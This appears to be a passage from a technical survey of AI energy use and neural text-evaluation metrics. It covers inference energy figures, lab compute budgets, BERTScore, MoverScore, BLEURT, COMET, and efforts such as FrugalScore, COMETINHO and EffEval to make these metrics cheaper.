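Until 2025, companies published almost nothing about how much energy a chat with a model uses. In June of that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining what the figure covered. In August Google published a method for measuring this energy and reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a 10-watt LED bulb uses in a minute and a half.

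Google's researchers measured 0.10 watt-hours for a median text prompt when they counted only the AI chips while they were working. The total rose to 0.24 watt-hours when they included the ordinary processors and memory around the chips, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and cooling and other overhead. That figure leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. Because it is a median for text prompts, it also gives little idea of the energy used by long reasoning tasks or by agents that work for hours.

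Carbon figures are even harder to compare. The French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token answer from its assistant, while Google reported 0.03 grams for its median prompt. Google's figure counts its clean energy purchases as a reduction in emissions, so the 38-fold gap doesn't measure the models' relative efficiency.

These figures can be compared with the energy that metrics use. A neural metric that takes half a second to score each output on a GPU drawing 350 watts uses about 0.05 watt-hours per output. If the model under test uses 0.24 watt-hours to write each output, scoring adds about a fifth to the energy. If it writes long answers at 5 watt-hours each, scoring adds about 1%.

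### How a lab divides its compute

Patterson and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that most companies spend more energy serving a model than training it. They cited estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80% to 90% of machine learning work. Those estimates cover the whole market, including the many firms that use models but never train a large one.

The division looks quite different inside a leading lab. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and $2 billion to serving users. If final training runs took 9.6% of the research spending, as Denain and Wu estimated, then roughly 7% of the total went to the final training of released models, 65% to other research, and 29% to serving users. These are shares of spending inferred from press reports, so the shares of energy could differ,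 and the balance may have changed as more people have used the products.

Since then, "inference" and "research" have begun to overlap, because researchers now hand much of their work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the research staff was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) put the median at $2,400 a day, which means it had quadrupled in about three months at most. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found even faster growth. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

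A typical OpenAI researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, not counting training runs, which comes to $288,000 over 120 working days, or about half a year. The whole LISA project would have cost a similar amount in the cloud, between $103,000 and $350,000. OpenAI's actual cost is probably well below the list price, and OpenAI has not published the energy involved.

The agents also seem to be raising demand for the rest of the compute. OpenAI reported in September that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It also said that its supply of compute had grown a lot over that time, so agents may not be the only cause. Researchers need a way to judge the result of each of those experiments.

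### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then fall within the decade. The title of their paper states this flatly, but the text makes it conditional on the whole field adopting four practices:

- choosing efficient model designs;
- using chips built for machine learning;
- computing in efficient cloud data centers;
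- picking locations with clean electricity.

"The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink" argues that the gains from better models, processors, data centers and locations multiply. By 2021, matching the quality of the 2017 Transformer took 83 times less energy and emitted 747 times less CO2 than training the original on a P100 in an average data center. GLaM, a Google language model from 2021, outperformed GPT-3 with about a fourteenth of the training emissions. The paper also reports that machine learning used 10% to 15% of Google's energy in the week measured each April from 2019 to 2021.

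Google's total energy consumption rose from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so even a steady share for machine learning would have meant a 26% increase in a year. The comparisons with the 2017 Transformer hold quality fixed, but labs mostly used more efficient computation to train larger models. Meta's figure for training Llama 3 in 2024, 11,390 tons of CO2e, is about 20 times the estimate for GPT-3.

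The forecast can't be tested directly because nobody publishes the worldwide emissions of AI training. The closest substitute is data center electricity use, which also includes serving users and everything unrelated to AI. It rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Jones, 2026) puts the growth for AI-focused data centers at 50%.

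The IEA had earlier estimated that data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, so growth of 17% implies about 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh, so data centers used about 1.7% of all electricity. If the other data centers did not cut their consumption, the growth rates imply that AI-focused centers used at most 34% of the data center total in 2024 and 44% in 2025, when 44% was about 0.7% of the world's electricity. The true share is probably lower, since the other centers were most likely growing too. These limits do not include AI run in ordinary data centers.

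The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports that the IEA expects data centers to use twice as much electricity by 2030 and demand from AI to triple, even though each task is becoming more efficient. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centers had already more than tripled in 18 months.

The forecast still has four years to run, and a cleaner grid could lower emissions while electricity use rises. But there is no sign of a plateau so far. Patterson and colleagues were right that the energy needed for a given result would keep falling quickly, but they underestimated how much more computing people would do.

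The 2021 paper acknowledges in a footnote that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and so increase energy use, but it treats this risk as preferable to continuing with inefficient models. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI in August 2026. The company restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments, and the GPU time allocated to them in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% the following week. Researchers ran other models instead, which made up about 85% of the drop.

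A lab that adopts a metric needing a tenth of the compute will probably use the freed GPUs to run more evaluations. It would learn more for the same money, but its electricity use might hardly change.

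## 2019 to 2021: metrics become neural networks

While some researchers were estimating the energy and compute needed to train language models, others were developing metrics that use neural networks to score generated text. Four such metrics, BERTScore, MoverScore, BLEURT and COMET, appeared between April 2019 and September 2020. Each runs a large pretrained network over the texts it compares, so scoring began to use the same kind of hardware as training.

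### Why counting words was no longer enough

By 2019, translation systems were neural networks that produced fluent sentences, often worded differently from the reference translations. This made BLEU's low scores for good paraphrases a bigger problem.

*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) compared BLEU's scores for single sentences with human ratings of German-to-English translations. BLEU gave low scores to bad translations, but also to good ones. This flaw mattered more as systems produced fewer bad translations.

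*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) tested BLEU on data from the 2019 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers collect human ratings. The test used pairs of translations of the same sentence whose ratings differed by more than 25 points out of 100, and counted how often BLEU ranked each pair as the judges had. BLEU did worst on German to English, where its Kendall's tau was 0.053. This means it ranked about 53% of the pairs as the judges had, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the six other languages translated into English, the figure was 59% to 66%.

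### BERTScore

A network such as BERT turns each token of a sentence into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use it in place of exact word matches:

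1. Run the network over the reference x and the output y.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every token of x and every token of y.
3. For each reference token, take its highest similarity to any output token. The average is the recall, R, which measures how much of the reference the output covers.
4. For each output token, take its highest similarity to any reference token. The average is the precision, P, which measures how much of the output the reference supports.
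5. Combine the two into F1.

R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. Suppose the reference is "prices fell sharply" and the output is "costs plunged today", with these invented similarities:

| | costs | plunged | today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **prices** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **fell** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
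| **sharply** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, so R is 0.80. The highest values in the columns are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so P is 0.67. The word "today" lowers P because nothing in the reference resembles it. F1 is 0.73. BLEU would be zero, because the two sentences have no word in common.

BERTScore needs no training on human ratings. Zhang and colleagues used some ratings only to choose which of the network's layers to take the vectors from. A middle or later layer usually worked better than the last one. In practice, scores fall in a narrow range, so BERTScore includes an optional rescaling that makes them easier to read without changing the ranking.

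On WMT's 2018 data, BERTScore improved on BLEU mainly in judging individual sentences. Its tau for single sentences was 0.404 for Czech to English, against 0.233 for BLEU, and 0.550 against 0.415 for German to English. The gain was smaller for whole systems, because BLEU's correlation with human ratings was already 0.97 or higher on six of the seven language pairs into English. On the seventh, Turkish to English, which had only five systems, BERTScore did worse than BLEU (0.499 against 0.657).

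BERTScore was also poor at catching factual errors. One translation said that job seekers lacked knowledge of English when the reference said German. Human judges ranked it 558th of 560 translations, while BLEU ranked it 313th and BERTScore 131st. The vectors for "German" and "English" are probably similar because the words appear in similar contexts.

### MoverScore

BERTScore lets several tokens share one match. In the example, "fell" and "sharply" both match "plunged". MoverScore forbids this by using Word Mover's Distance, which Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, had introduced for comparing documents. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its words. Moving weight from a word in one text to a word in the other costs the amount moved times the distance between their vectors. The distance between the texts is the lowest total cost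 of moving all the weight:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ = aᵢ and Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ = bⱼ, with no Fᵢⱼ below zero

Fᵢⱼ is the weight moved from word i to word j, Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and aᵢ and bⱼ are the words' weights. The two constraints require each word i to send out exactly aᵢ and each word j in the other text to receive exactly bⱼ. MoverScore gives rare words more weight and measures the straight-line distance between word vectors.

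In this simplified example, each word has a weight of 1/3, and the distance between two words is 1 minus their similarity. The arrangement with the smallest total distance pairs "prices" with "costs", "fell" with "plunged" and "sharply" with "today". The distances are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, so their weighted sum is 0.37.

Word Mover's Distance is slower to compute than BERTScore because its matches depend on one another. BERTScore picks the best match for each token independently, so one pass through the n × n table of similarities is enough. In Word Mover's Distance, matching "plunged" with "fell" leaves "sharply" with a worse match, and finding a better arrangement may require several swaps. One standard method adds the words one at a time and, for each new word, searches for the chain of swaps that makes room for it and adds the least total distance. Each search may go through all n² entries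 of the table, and there are n searches, so the work grows with n³. Kusner and colleagues' *WMD Poster* gives the growth as n³ log n. At that rate, doubling the length of both texts multiplies the work by slightly more than eight.

Kusner and colleagues also proposed a faster approximation that drops one of the two constraints, so that every word moves to its nearest neighbour. *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants* (2019) gives the formula, which computes this distance in both directions and keeps the larger value. In the example the two distances are 0.20 and 0.33, which are 1 − R and 1 − P from BERTScore. So BERTScore already computes the approximation, while MoverScore does the exact calculation.

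MoverScore's exact matching seems to have helped very little. Zhao and colleagues reported that MoverScore had an average correlation of 0.743 with human ratings on WMT's 2017 data, against 0.719 for BERTScore. But they had also fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and without that step MoverScore reached 0.725. When Zhang and colleagues gave BERTScore the same improvements, it did better than the single-word version of MoverScore on five of seven language pairs. Each group was testing its own metric against a rival's, but Zhao and colleagues agreed that exact matching helped only marginally.

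### BLEURT and COMET

BERTScore and MoverScore use formulas that people wrote. BLEURT and COMET instead learn from human ratings what a good output looks like.

BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) compares an English output with an English reference and predicts the rating a person would give. It runs BERT over the two sentences together and adds one layer that turns the result into a number. Sellam, Das and Parikh had few ratings to train on. They had 5,360 for the test on WMT's 2017 data, 9,492 for 2018 and 147,691 for 2019. They therefore first trained the network on 6.5 million pairs, which they made by altering 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They replaced words, dropped words, or translated the passages into another language and back. The network learned to predict several automatic signals for each pair, including its BLEU score and its BERTScore.

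The extra stage made BLEURT more reliable on translations better than those it had trained on. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training it on low-rated translations and scoring high-rated ones. Without the extra stage, BLEURT fell below BLEU once the gap in ratings was large enough, but with it, BLEURT stayed ahead in all but the most extreme test. Any metric trained on old ratings faces this problem, because translation systems keep improving.

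COMET takes three texts: the source, the translation and the reference. A multilingual network encodes each one separately, and COMET averages the token vectors into one vector per text. Rei and colleagues trained three versions on different kinds of human judgment:

- The first learned from 173,000 translations, together with versions that people had corrected, to predict how much editing a translation needs.
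- The second learned from 12,000 translated customer-support messages in which trained annotators had marked the errors. A major error counted five times as much as a minor one, and a critical error ten times as much.
- The third learned from pairs of translations in WMT's 2017 and 2018 data to place the better one closer to the source and the reference.

The first two versions pass the vectors, with their products and differences, through a small network that outputs a score. The third computes its score from the distances between the vectors.

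The third version did best in most tests. For English to German in 2019, its tau was 0.427, compared with 0.369 for BERTScore using the same underlying network and 0.248 for BLEU. This means it ranked 71% of the pairs as the judges had, compared with 68% for BERTScore and 62% for BLEU. Training on the same kind of ratings from the two previous years gave it an advantage. The second version performed about as well as the first on most language pairs with a fourteenth of the training examples, so detailed annotation may partly make up for a small dataset.

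Human work was probably the most expensive part of both metrics. WMT's organisers collected 15 scores for each translation in their 2017 test data, so 1,000 rated translations took 15,000 judgments. Unbabel, the translation company where Rei and colleagues worked, owned the 12,000 annotated messages, and other groups could not use them. Computing needs were modest by comparison. Rei and colleagues trained every version on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory. Sellam and colleagues trained on the synthetic pairs for 800,000 steps using Google's TPUs, although most of the benefit came in the first 400,000.

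### What the better scores cost

In 2021 Kamal Eddine and colleagues timed BERTScore and MoverScore on four sets of summaries, with about 10,000 pairs each, and on WMT's 2019 translations into English. RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-XLarge are larger successors to BERT.

| Metric and network | Parameters | Time, summaries | Correlation, summaries | Time, translations | Correlation, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
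| BERTScore, BERT-Base | 110 million | 3m 28s | 0.647 / 0.547 | 2m 09s | 0.419 |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 5m 17s | 0.642 / 0.554 | 3m 03s | 0.432 |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa-XLarge | 900 million | 6m 20s | 0.645 / 0.560 | 3m 49s | 0.445 |
| MoverScore, BERT-Base | 110 million | 301m 29s | 0.665 / 0.554 | 64m 32s | 0.440 |

The correlations are Pearson's r for single summaries or sentences. The first figure for summaries uses ratings of how much of the references' important content a summary includes, and the second uses ratings of content and readability together.

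Moving BERTScore from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-XLarge multiplied the parameters by eight but the time by only 1.8. The larger network raised the correlation on translations by 0.026 and made almost no difference on summaries. On summaries, MoverScore took 87 times as long as BERTScore with the same network and raised the correlation by 0.018 on content and 0.007 on the combined rating. On translations, it took 30 times as long and still did slightly worse than BERTScore with DeBERTa-XLarge, which took a seventeenth of the time.

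Even moving from word counting to BERTScore helped little on summaries. Zhao and colleagues tested ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the references. Its correlation with the content ratings of the 2008 summaries was 0.747, compared with 0.750 for BERTScore and 0.760 for MoverScore. They thought exact word matches suited these summaries because many of the systems copied sentences from the source articles.

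MoverScore's 301 minutes may not be typical. *Can we do that simpler?* (Grünwald, Leiter and Eger, 2022) timed each of its steps on news translations, one pair at a time. Computing the vectors took 285 milliseconds, and finding the optimal arrangement took 5.6, about 2% of the total. The summaries were much longer, at up to 100 words. The second step is cubic, so a text four times as long would take at least 64 times as long, or about 360 milliseconds. Length could therefore explain much of the time on summaries, but not the 64 minutes on translations. Some of that gap probably comes from the hardware and how the program was run, but Kamal Eddine and colleagues do not state which machine they used.

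### Three objections to expensive metrics

Kamal Eddine and colleagues objected to these metrics because of their environmental impact, the hardware they require and the time they add to experiments. Grünwald and colleagues repeated the first two objections a year later.

The timings give little support to the environmental objection. A GPU drawing 350 watts for 6 minutes and 20 seconds uses about 0.04 kWh. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training the base Transformer once used 27 kWh, enough for about 730 such evaluations. A 301-minute MoverScore run would use about 1.8 kWh at the same power, so 15 runs would use about as much energy as the training. The environmental impact would matter more when a metric scores millions of sentences to filter training data.

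The only evidence for unequal access is one report, which both papers use. Kamal Eddine and colleagues could not run some of the best versions of BERTScore, based on DeBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-XLarge, on a GPU with 12 GB of memory. The weights of the larger network would take up only about 3.6 GB at four bytes each, so scoring fewer pairs at a time might have helped. Researchers with smaller GPUs could also use BERT-Base, which lowered correlation on translations by 0.026, so the memory limit only slightly reduced the quality of their evaluations. Training a metric like COMET was harder, because it required thousands of human ratings.

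Some neural metrics slow down experiments much more than others. Zhang and colleagues scored a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds with BERTScore, against 5.4 seconds with a common BLEU program. They called the difference marginal, which is fair even for a researcher who scores the model after every epoch. A researcher who used MoverScore to score as many summaries as Kamal Eddine and colleagues did, after each of 20 epochs, would wait 100 hours. MoverScore is therefore slow enough to hold up experiments, and its extra time went into a matching step that barely improved its scores.

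Rei and colleagues had themselves described the number of parameters and the running time of pretrained networks as a burden, and they planned to try smaller networks such as DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT.

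## 2021 to 2023: smaller versions of neural metrics

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tried to reduce the compute that neural metrics need without losing much agreement with human judges. They trained small networks to copy a metric's scores, removed layers from large networks, used smaller networks in existing formulas, and removed repeated computation. Accuracy usually fell only slightly. The time saved is harder to determine because it depends on the processor, how many texts are scored at once, and which slow metric the researchers chose for comparison.

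### FrugalScore

Kamal Eddine and colleagues trained a small network to predict the score that an expensive metric would give. They built FrugalScore in these steps:

1. Create pairs of related English texts. Four summarization models each summarized 287,112 news articles, which gave ten pairs per article once the human summary was included. Translation programs turned film subtitles into French, Arabic and German and back into English (back-translation). A third program masked half the words in Wikipedia passages, shuffled the sentences and tried to restore the original (denoising).
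2. Sample 4.5 million of these pairs and label each one with its score from the expensive metric.
3. Train a miniature version of BERT, with 4.4, 29.1 or 41.7 million parameters, to predict the label. The network reads both texts together, and one added layer turns its output into a number.
4. Optionally, continue the training on human ratings.

Training minimises the mean squared error, where sₙ is the network's score for pair n, ŝₙ is the label and N is the number of pairs:

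loss = (1/N) × Σₙ (sₙ − ŝₙ)²

An alternative that needs no training is to run BERTScore itself on the same miniature model. The table compares this with a FrugalScore model trained to copy BERTScore with BERT-Base. BERTScore with BERT-Base had correlations of 0.647 on summaries and 0.419 on translations.

| Network | BERTScore, summaries | FrugalScore, summaries | BERTScore, translations | FrugalScore, translations |
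|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 0.554 | 0.649 | 0.376 | 0.384 |
| BERT-Small | 0.616 | 0.647 | 0.391 | 0.413 |
| BERT-Medium | 0.627 | 0.648 | 0.398 | 0.419 |

With BERT-Tiny, the two methods took almost the same time on the summaries (87 and 88 seconds), and the copy's correlation was 0.095 higher on summaries but only 0.008 higher on translations. Kamal Eddine and colleagues wrote that every copy significantly outperformed BERTScore on a miniature, but their table has two small exceptions, both among the copies of BERTScore with RoBERTa-Large. The BERT-Tiny copy scored 0.375 on translations, against 0.376 for BERTScore on the same miniature. The BERT-Medium copy scored 0.521 on the combined rating of content and readability, against 0.524.

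Adding human ratings to the synthetic pairs improved the results further. Kamal Eddine and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Small on one year of rated summaries and tested it on other years. Trained on the ratings alone, it reached an average correlation of 0.639 with the content ratings, slightly below the 0.647 of a copy trained only on the synthetic pairs. Trained on both, it reached 0.691, higher than any of the compute-intensive metrics. The averages cover slightly different sets of years, so this comparison is approximate.

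### Where "24 times faster" comes from

According to its abstract, FrugalScore keeps 96.8% of the original metrics' performance on average, runs 24 times faster and has 35 times fewer parameters. The percentage is FrugalScore's correlation with human ratings divided by the original metric's. Plain BERTScore run on the three miniature models already reaches about 91% by the same calculation, so the training on 4.5 million pairs adds about six percentage points.

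The average speedup is more misleading. The table shows how many times faster each copy ran than the metric it had learned to imitate.

| Original metric | BERT-Tiny, summaries | BERT-Medium, summaries | BERT-Tiny, translations | BERT-Medium, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, BERT-Base | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-Large | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa-XLarge | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
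| MoverScore, BERT-Base | 206 | 82 | 50 | 34 |
| Mean | 54 | 21 | 14 | 10 |

MoverScore, whose exact matching of words is slow, accounts for almost all of each mean speedup. Across all the smaller versions, including those with BERT-Small, the mean speedup is 24 and the median is 2.4. Without MoverScore, the mean is 2.1. Grünwald and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most of the speedups seemed to be factors of two or three.

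A researcher who found MoverScore too slow could already switch to BERTScore with BERT-Base, which scored the summaries in 3 minutes and 28 seconds. The BERT-Medium copies took longer, 3 minutes and 41 seconds, although they have less than half as many parameters.

The slowness probably comes from feeding both texts to the network together. The computation in a Transformer's attention layers grows with the square of the text's length, so one joined text of 2n tokens needs twice as much attention computation as two separate texts of n tokens. The program also has to process a reference again for every summary it is compared with, and each of these references had about 50 summaries. BERTScore can process each reference once and reuse the vectors.

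Some of the published times contradict each other. For the small and medium copies of BERTScore with BERT-Base on summaries, the appendix gives 1 minute 35 seconds and 1 minute 55 seconds, but the main table gives 2 minutes 29 seconds and 3 minutes 41 seconds. The appendix times match those for translations, so someone probably copied them into the wrong rows. The text also repeats the summary speedups of 32 and 21 for translations, where the main table implies about 12 and 10. The headline speedup of 24 agrees with the main table, so these errors did not affect it.

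Making a copy also takes compute. Training took 10 hours for BERT-Tiny and 33 for BERT-Medium on one GPU, and the original metric first had to score 4.5 million pairs, about 110 times as many as the four sets of summaries contain. At the speeds in the table, the BERT-Tiny copy of BERTScore with DeBERTa-XLarge would have to score about 11 million pairs before it saved any time overall. One research group might never score that many, but Kamal Eddine and colleagues released their trained metrics, so the savings can add up across many groups. A single large job, such as filtering a collection of training text, could also save more time than making the copy took.

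### COMETINHO

COMET's developers changed both its code and its network. *Searching for COMETINHO* (Rei, Farinha and colleagues, 2022) begins with changes that do not alter the metric.

COMET encodes the source, the translation and the reference separately. When comparing eight systems on the same test set, the program used to encode each source and each reference eight times. Caching the vectors for reuse cuts the encodings from 24 to 10 for each source sentence. A second change was to sort the sentences by length. A GPU processes a batch of sentences as a rectangular table, so the program pads every sentence to the length of the longest one. Sorting reduces this padding by putting sentences of similar length together.

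Sorting and caching together cut the time for one system from 34.7 to 21.1 seconds, or 39%, and the time for eight systems from 265.9 to 91.9 seconds, or 65%. With only one system there is little to reuse, so nearly all of the 39% must come from sorting. At that speed, eight systems would have taken 169 seconds without caching, which cut the time by a further 46%.

Rei and colleagues then made the network smaller, in two ways. All the timings below already include caching and sorting.

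Pruning removes parts of a trained network. COMET learns a weight for each layer of its underlying network, XLM-R, and the top layers had low weights. Removing up to five of them did not lower the correlation with human ratings on the development data. The final pruned version also had narrower layers and two fewer attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) per layer. It had 21% fewer parameters and took 37% less time. The time fell by more than the parameter count because many of XLM-R's parameters are in a table that converts tokens to vectors, and looking up a row takes almost no time, however large the table is.

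For distillation, the team trained a network with a fifth of COMET's parameters to match the average score of five COMET models. They took 25 million sentence pairs in 15 language combinations, used translation programs to produce a better and a worse translation of each source sentence, and scored the translations with the five models. This gave 45 million training examples.

| Metric | Parameters | Seconds per 1,000 | Kendall's tau, high-resource languages | Kendall's tau, low-resource languages |
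|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | none | not given | 0.097 | 0.229 |
| chrF | none | not given | 0.154 | 0.308 |
| BERTScore | 179 million | not given | 0.193 | 0.303 |
| COMET | 582 million | 31.3 | 0.271 | 0.392 |
| COMET, pruned | 460 million | 19.7 | 0.266 | 0.377 |
| COMET, distilled | 119 million | 14.7 | 0.258 | 0.344 |

Distillation lowered tau by 0.013 on languages with plenty of text to train on, such as German, Russian and Chinese. This means that the metric disagreed with the judges on fewer than one extra pair in a hundred. The loss was almost four times as large on the second group, which included Zulu, Xhosa, Hausa and Icelandic.

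The distilled metric also did worse on some language pairs than on average. From English to Hausa, tau fell from 0.234 to 0.145, below the 0.186 of chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters and needs no neural network. chrF also beat the distilled metric in both directions between Zulu and Xhosa. Researchers working on these languages often have little money for compute, so the people who most need a small metric may get the least reliable one.

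In a comparison of eight systems, caching and sorting saved 174 seconds without loss of accuracy. If distillation made the remaining 92 seconds of computation run 2.1 times faster, the speedup measured per 1,000 examples, it would have saved another 49 seconds.

The separate encoding also matters for minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a translation system generates many candidates, uses the metric to score each one with every other candidate as its reference, and returns the one with the highest average. With 200 candidates, that makes 39,800 comparisons per sentence. COMET has to encode only the source and the 200 candidates, and a small network then does the comparisons. BLEURT and FrugalScore read the candidate and reference together, so they would need a full pass for each comparison. A large metric that encodes texts separately could easily take less compute here than a small one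 that reads them together.

### EffEval

Kamal Eddine and colleagues found that a miniature BERT does much worse than BERT-Base when used in BERTScore. Grünwald and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with different small networks. *EffEval* (Larionov, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) extended that work with experiments on training.

They tested 16 lighter networks in six metrics on translation data from WMT's 2015, 2016 and 2021 editions. BERTScore, MoverScore and BaryScore compare the vectors of an output and a reference. BARTScore uses the probabilities that a text generator assigns to the output. XMoverScore and SentSim compare a translation directly with its source. The table gives averages for the first three metrics, relative to the same metrics with BERT-Base.

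| Network | Correlation kept | Speed on a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99% | 1.6 times faster |
| TinyBERT | 97% | 5.4 times faster |
| DeeBERT | 96% | 1.1 times faster |
| BERT-Tiny | 88% | 9.0 times faster |

TinyBERT and BERT-Tiny are different networks, despite their similar names. BERT-Tiny has two layers and learned directly from text, while TinyBERT has four and learned to reproduce both the outputs and the intermediate results of BERT-Base. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement with Kamal Eddine and colleagues, whose small models came from the same family as BERT-Tiny. A researcher can train a small network to copy a metric or, with no extra work, use one that has already learned to copy BERT.

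Some smaller networks did better than the originals. A compact network called mMiniLM raised XMoverScore's correlation by 0.032, and a distilled version of BART raised BARTScore's by 0.02 while running 1.8 times faster on a CPU. But the networks' relative quality on the 2021 data had a correlation as low as 0.20 with their relative quality on the older sets, so the best network for one test set might not be the best for another.

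### CPU and GPU

BERTScore's usual network for English is RoBERTa-Large. Replacing it with TinyBERT made BERTScore up to 27 times faster on a CPU but only 2.2 times faster on a GPU. According to a survey of compression methods that Grünwald and colleagues cited, the speedups differ because GPUs handle the large matrix multiplications in a network's feed-forward layers very efficiently but gain less on the many smaller steps of attention. A small network also leaves much of the GPU idle.

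All these timings are for scoring one pair at a time (a batch size of 1). Larionov and colleagues repeated part of the test with larger batches. The table gives milliseconds per segment for BERTScore on the 2015 data.

| Network | CPU, batch of 1 | CPU, batch of 64 | GPU, batch of 1 | GPU, batch of 64 | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84 | 9 | 21 | 2 | 0.729 |
| DistilBERT | 32 | 5 | 13 | 2 | 0.709 |
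| TinyBERT | 15 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 0.707 |
| BERT-Tiny | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.635 |

Raising the batch size from 1 to 64 made BERT-Base about ten times faster on the GPU. Replacing BERT-Base with TinyBERT at a batch size of 1 only doubled the speed, and it lowered the correlation by 0.022. At a batch size of 64, all four networks took 1 or 2 milliseconds, times too close to distinguish at this precision. Larger batches need more memory, but a researcher with a reasonable GPU should try them before giving up any accuracy.

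This weakens the example that Larionov and colleagues used to show how much compute and energy metrics use. They imagined a competition with 50 translation systems, five language pairs and 30,000 segments per pair, or 7.5 million segments in all. At 34 milliseconds per segment, BERTScore with RoBERTa-Large would take 71 hours on a GPU and emit about 8 kg of CO2e. TinyBERT would take 31 hours and emit 3.6 kg. Both estimates assume a batch size of 1. If a larger batch sped up RoBERTa-Large as much as it did BERT-Base, RoBERTa-Large would finish in about 7 hours.

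They also described TinyBERT as keeping 97% of the quality in this example, but that figure comes from comparisons with BERT-Base. Against RoBERTa-Large, they reported a drop in correlation of less than 0.06.

The case for small networks is stronger for people without a GPU. Scoring the same competition on a CPU would take more than 950 hours with RoBERTa-Large and just under 45 with TinyBERT. An ordinary test set of 3,000 sentences would take 23 minutes with RoBERTa-Large and about one minute with TinyBERT. A student with a laptop could use the larger model for a single evaluation, but it would be too slow to run after every epoch.

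The estimated emissions on a CPU are less reliable. Larionov and colleagues put them at 5.4 kg and 0.26 kg, using a power draw of 15 watts. That wattage suits a laptop processor, but they averaged their CPU times over a personal computer and a server, and servers draw much more power. None of the four estimates includes PUE.

Grünwald and colleagues found that FrugalScore's copies ran faster than their own lighter metrics on a GPU, but on a CPU all of their lighter metrics ran faster than two of the larger copies. They judged MoverScore with TinyBERT the best compromise between speed and quality on a CPU.

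### Six milliseconds or five hours

Speeding up MoverScore's exact matching of words saved little, because that step made up only about 2% of the total time. Larionov and colleagues replaced it with two approximations, one that compares only the average vectors of the two texts and the nearest-neighbour version that Kusner and colleagues had proposed. These cut the matching time from 5.6 milliseconds to 0.6 and 0.4. The nearest-neighbour version still took 292.4 milliseconds in total, against 291.9 for exact matching, because small variations in the encoding time were larger than the saving.

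The two approximations also made MoverScore less accurate, lowering its average correlation from 0.54 to 0.43 and 0.39, although on the 2021 data the nearest-neighbour version did better than the original. Larionov and colleagues could not rule out a mistake in their code. BERTScore gives some reason to suspect one, since it uses much the same matching and does almost as well as the original MoverScore.

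The FrugalScore tests, in which MoverScore took five hours to score summaries, differed from these tests in batch size, hardware and text length. Nobody has measured how much each difference mattered.

Batch size and hardware probably matter most for translations. Encoding took 285 milliseconds in the EffEval tests, which suggests that they ran on a CPU, one pair at a time. On a GPU with batches of 64, BERTScore with the same network took about 2 milliseconds per segment. If matching still took 5.6 milliseconds, its share of the total time would rise from 2% to well over half.

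Text length matters more for summaries. If the published time of five hours covers all four sets of summaries, about 40,000 pairs, each pair took about 450 milliseconds. Cubic growth implies a similar time, 360 milliseconds or more, for texts four times as long as the news translations, so matching probably took most of the five hours.

On translations, 2 milliseconds for encoding and 5.6 for matching would make MoverScore about four times slower than BERTScore, but Kamal Eddine and colleagues measured a factor of 30. A slow processor for the matching step could explain part of the gap, and so could a few very long sentences, because matching time grows with the cube of sentence length.

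### Cheaper training with adapters

Metrics like COMET also need compute for training. Larionov and colleagues tried to reduce it with adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a large network while its original weights stay fixed. Training then updates only a small number of weights.

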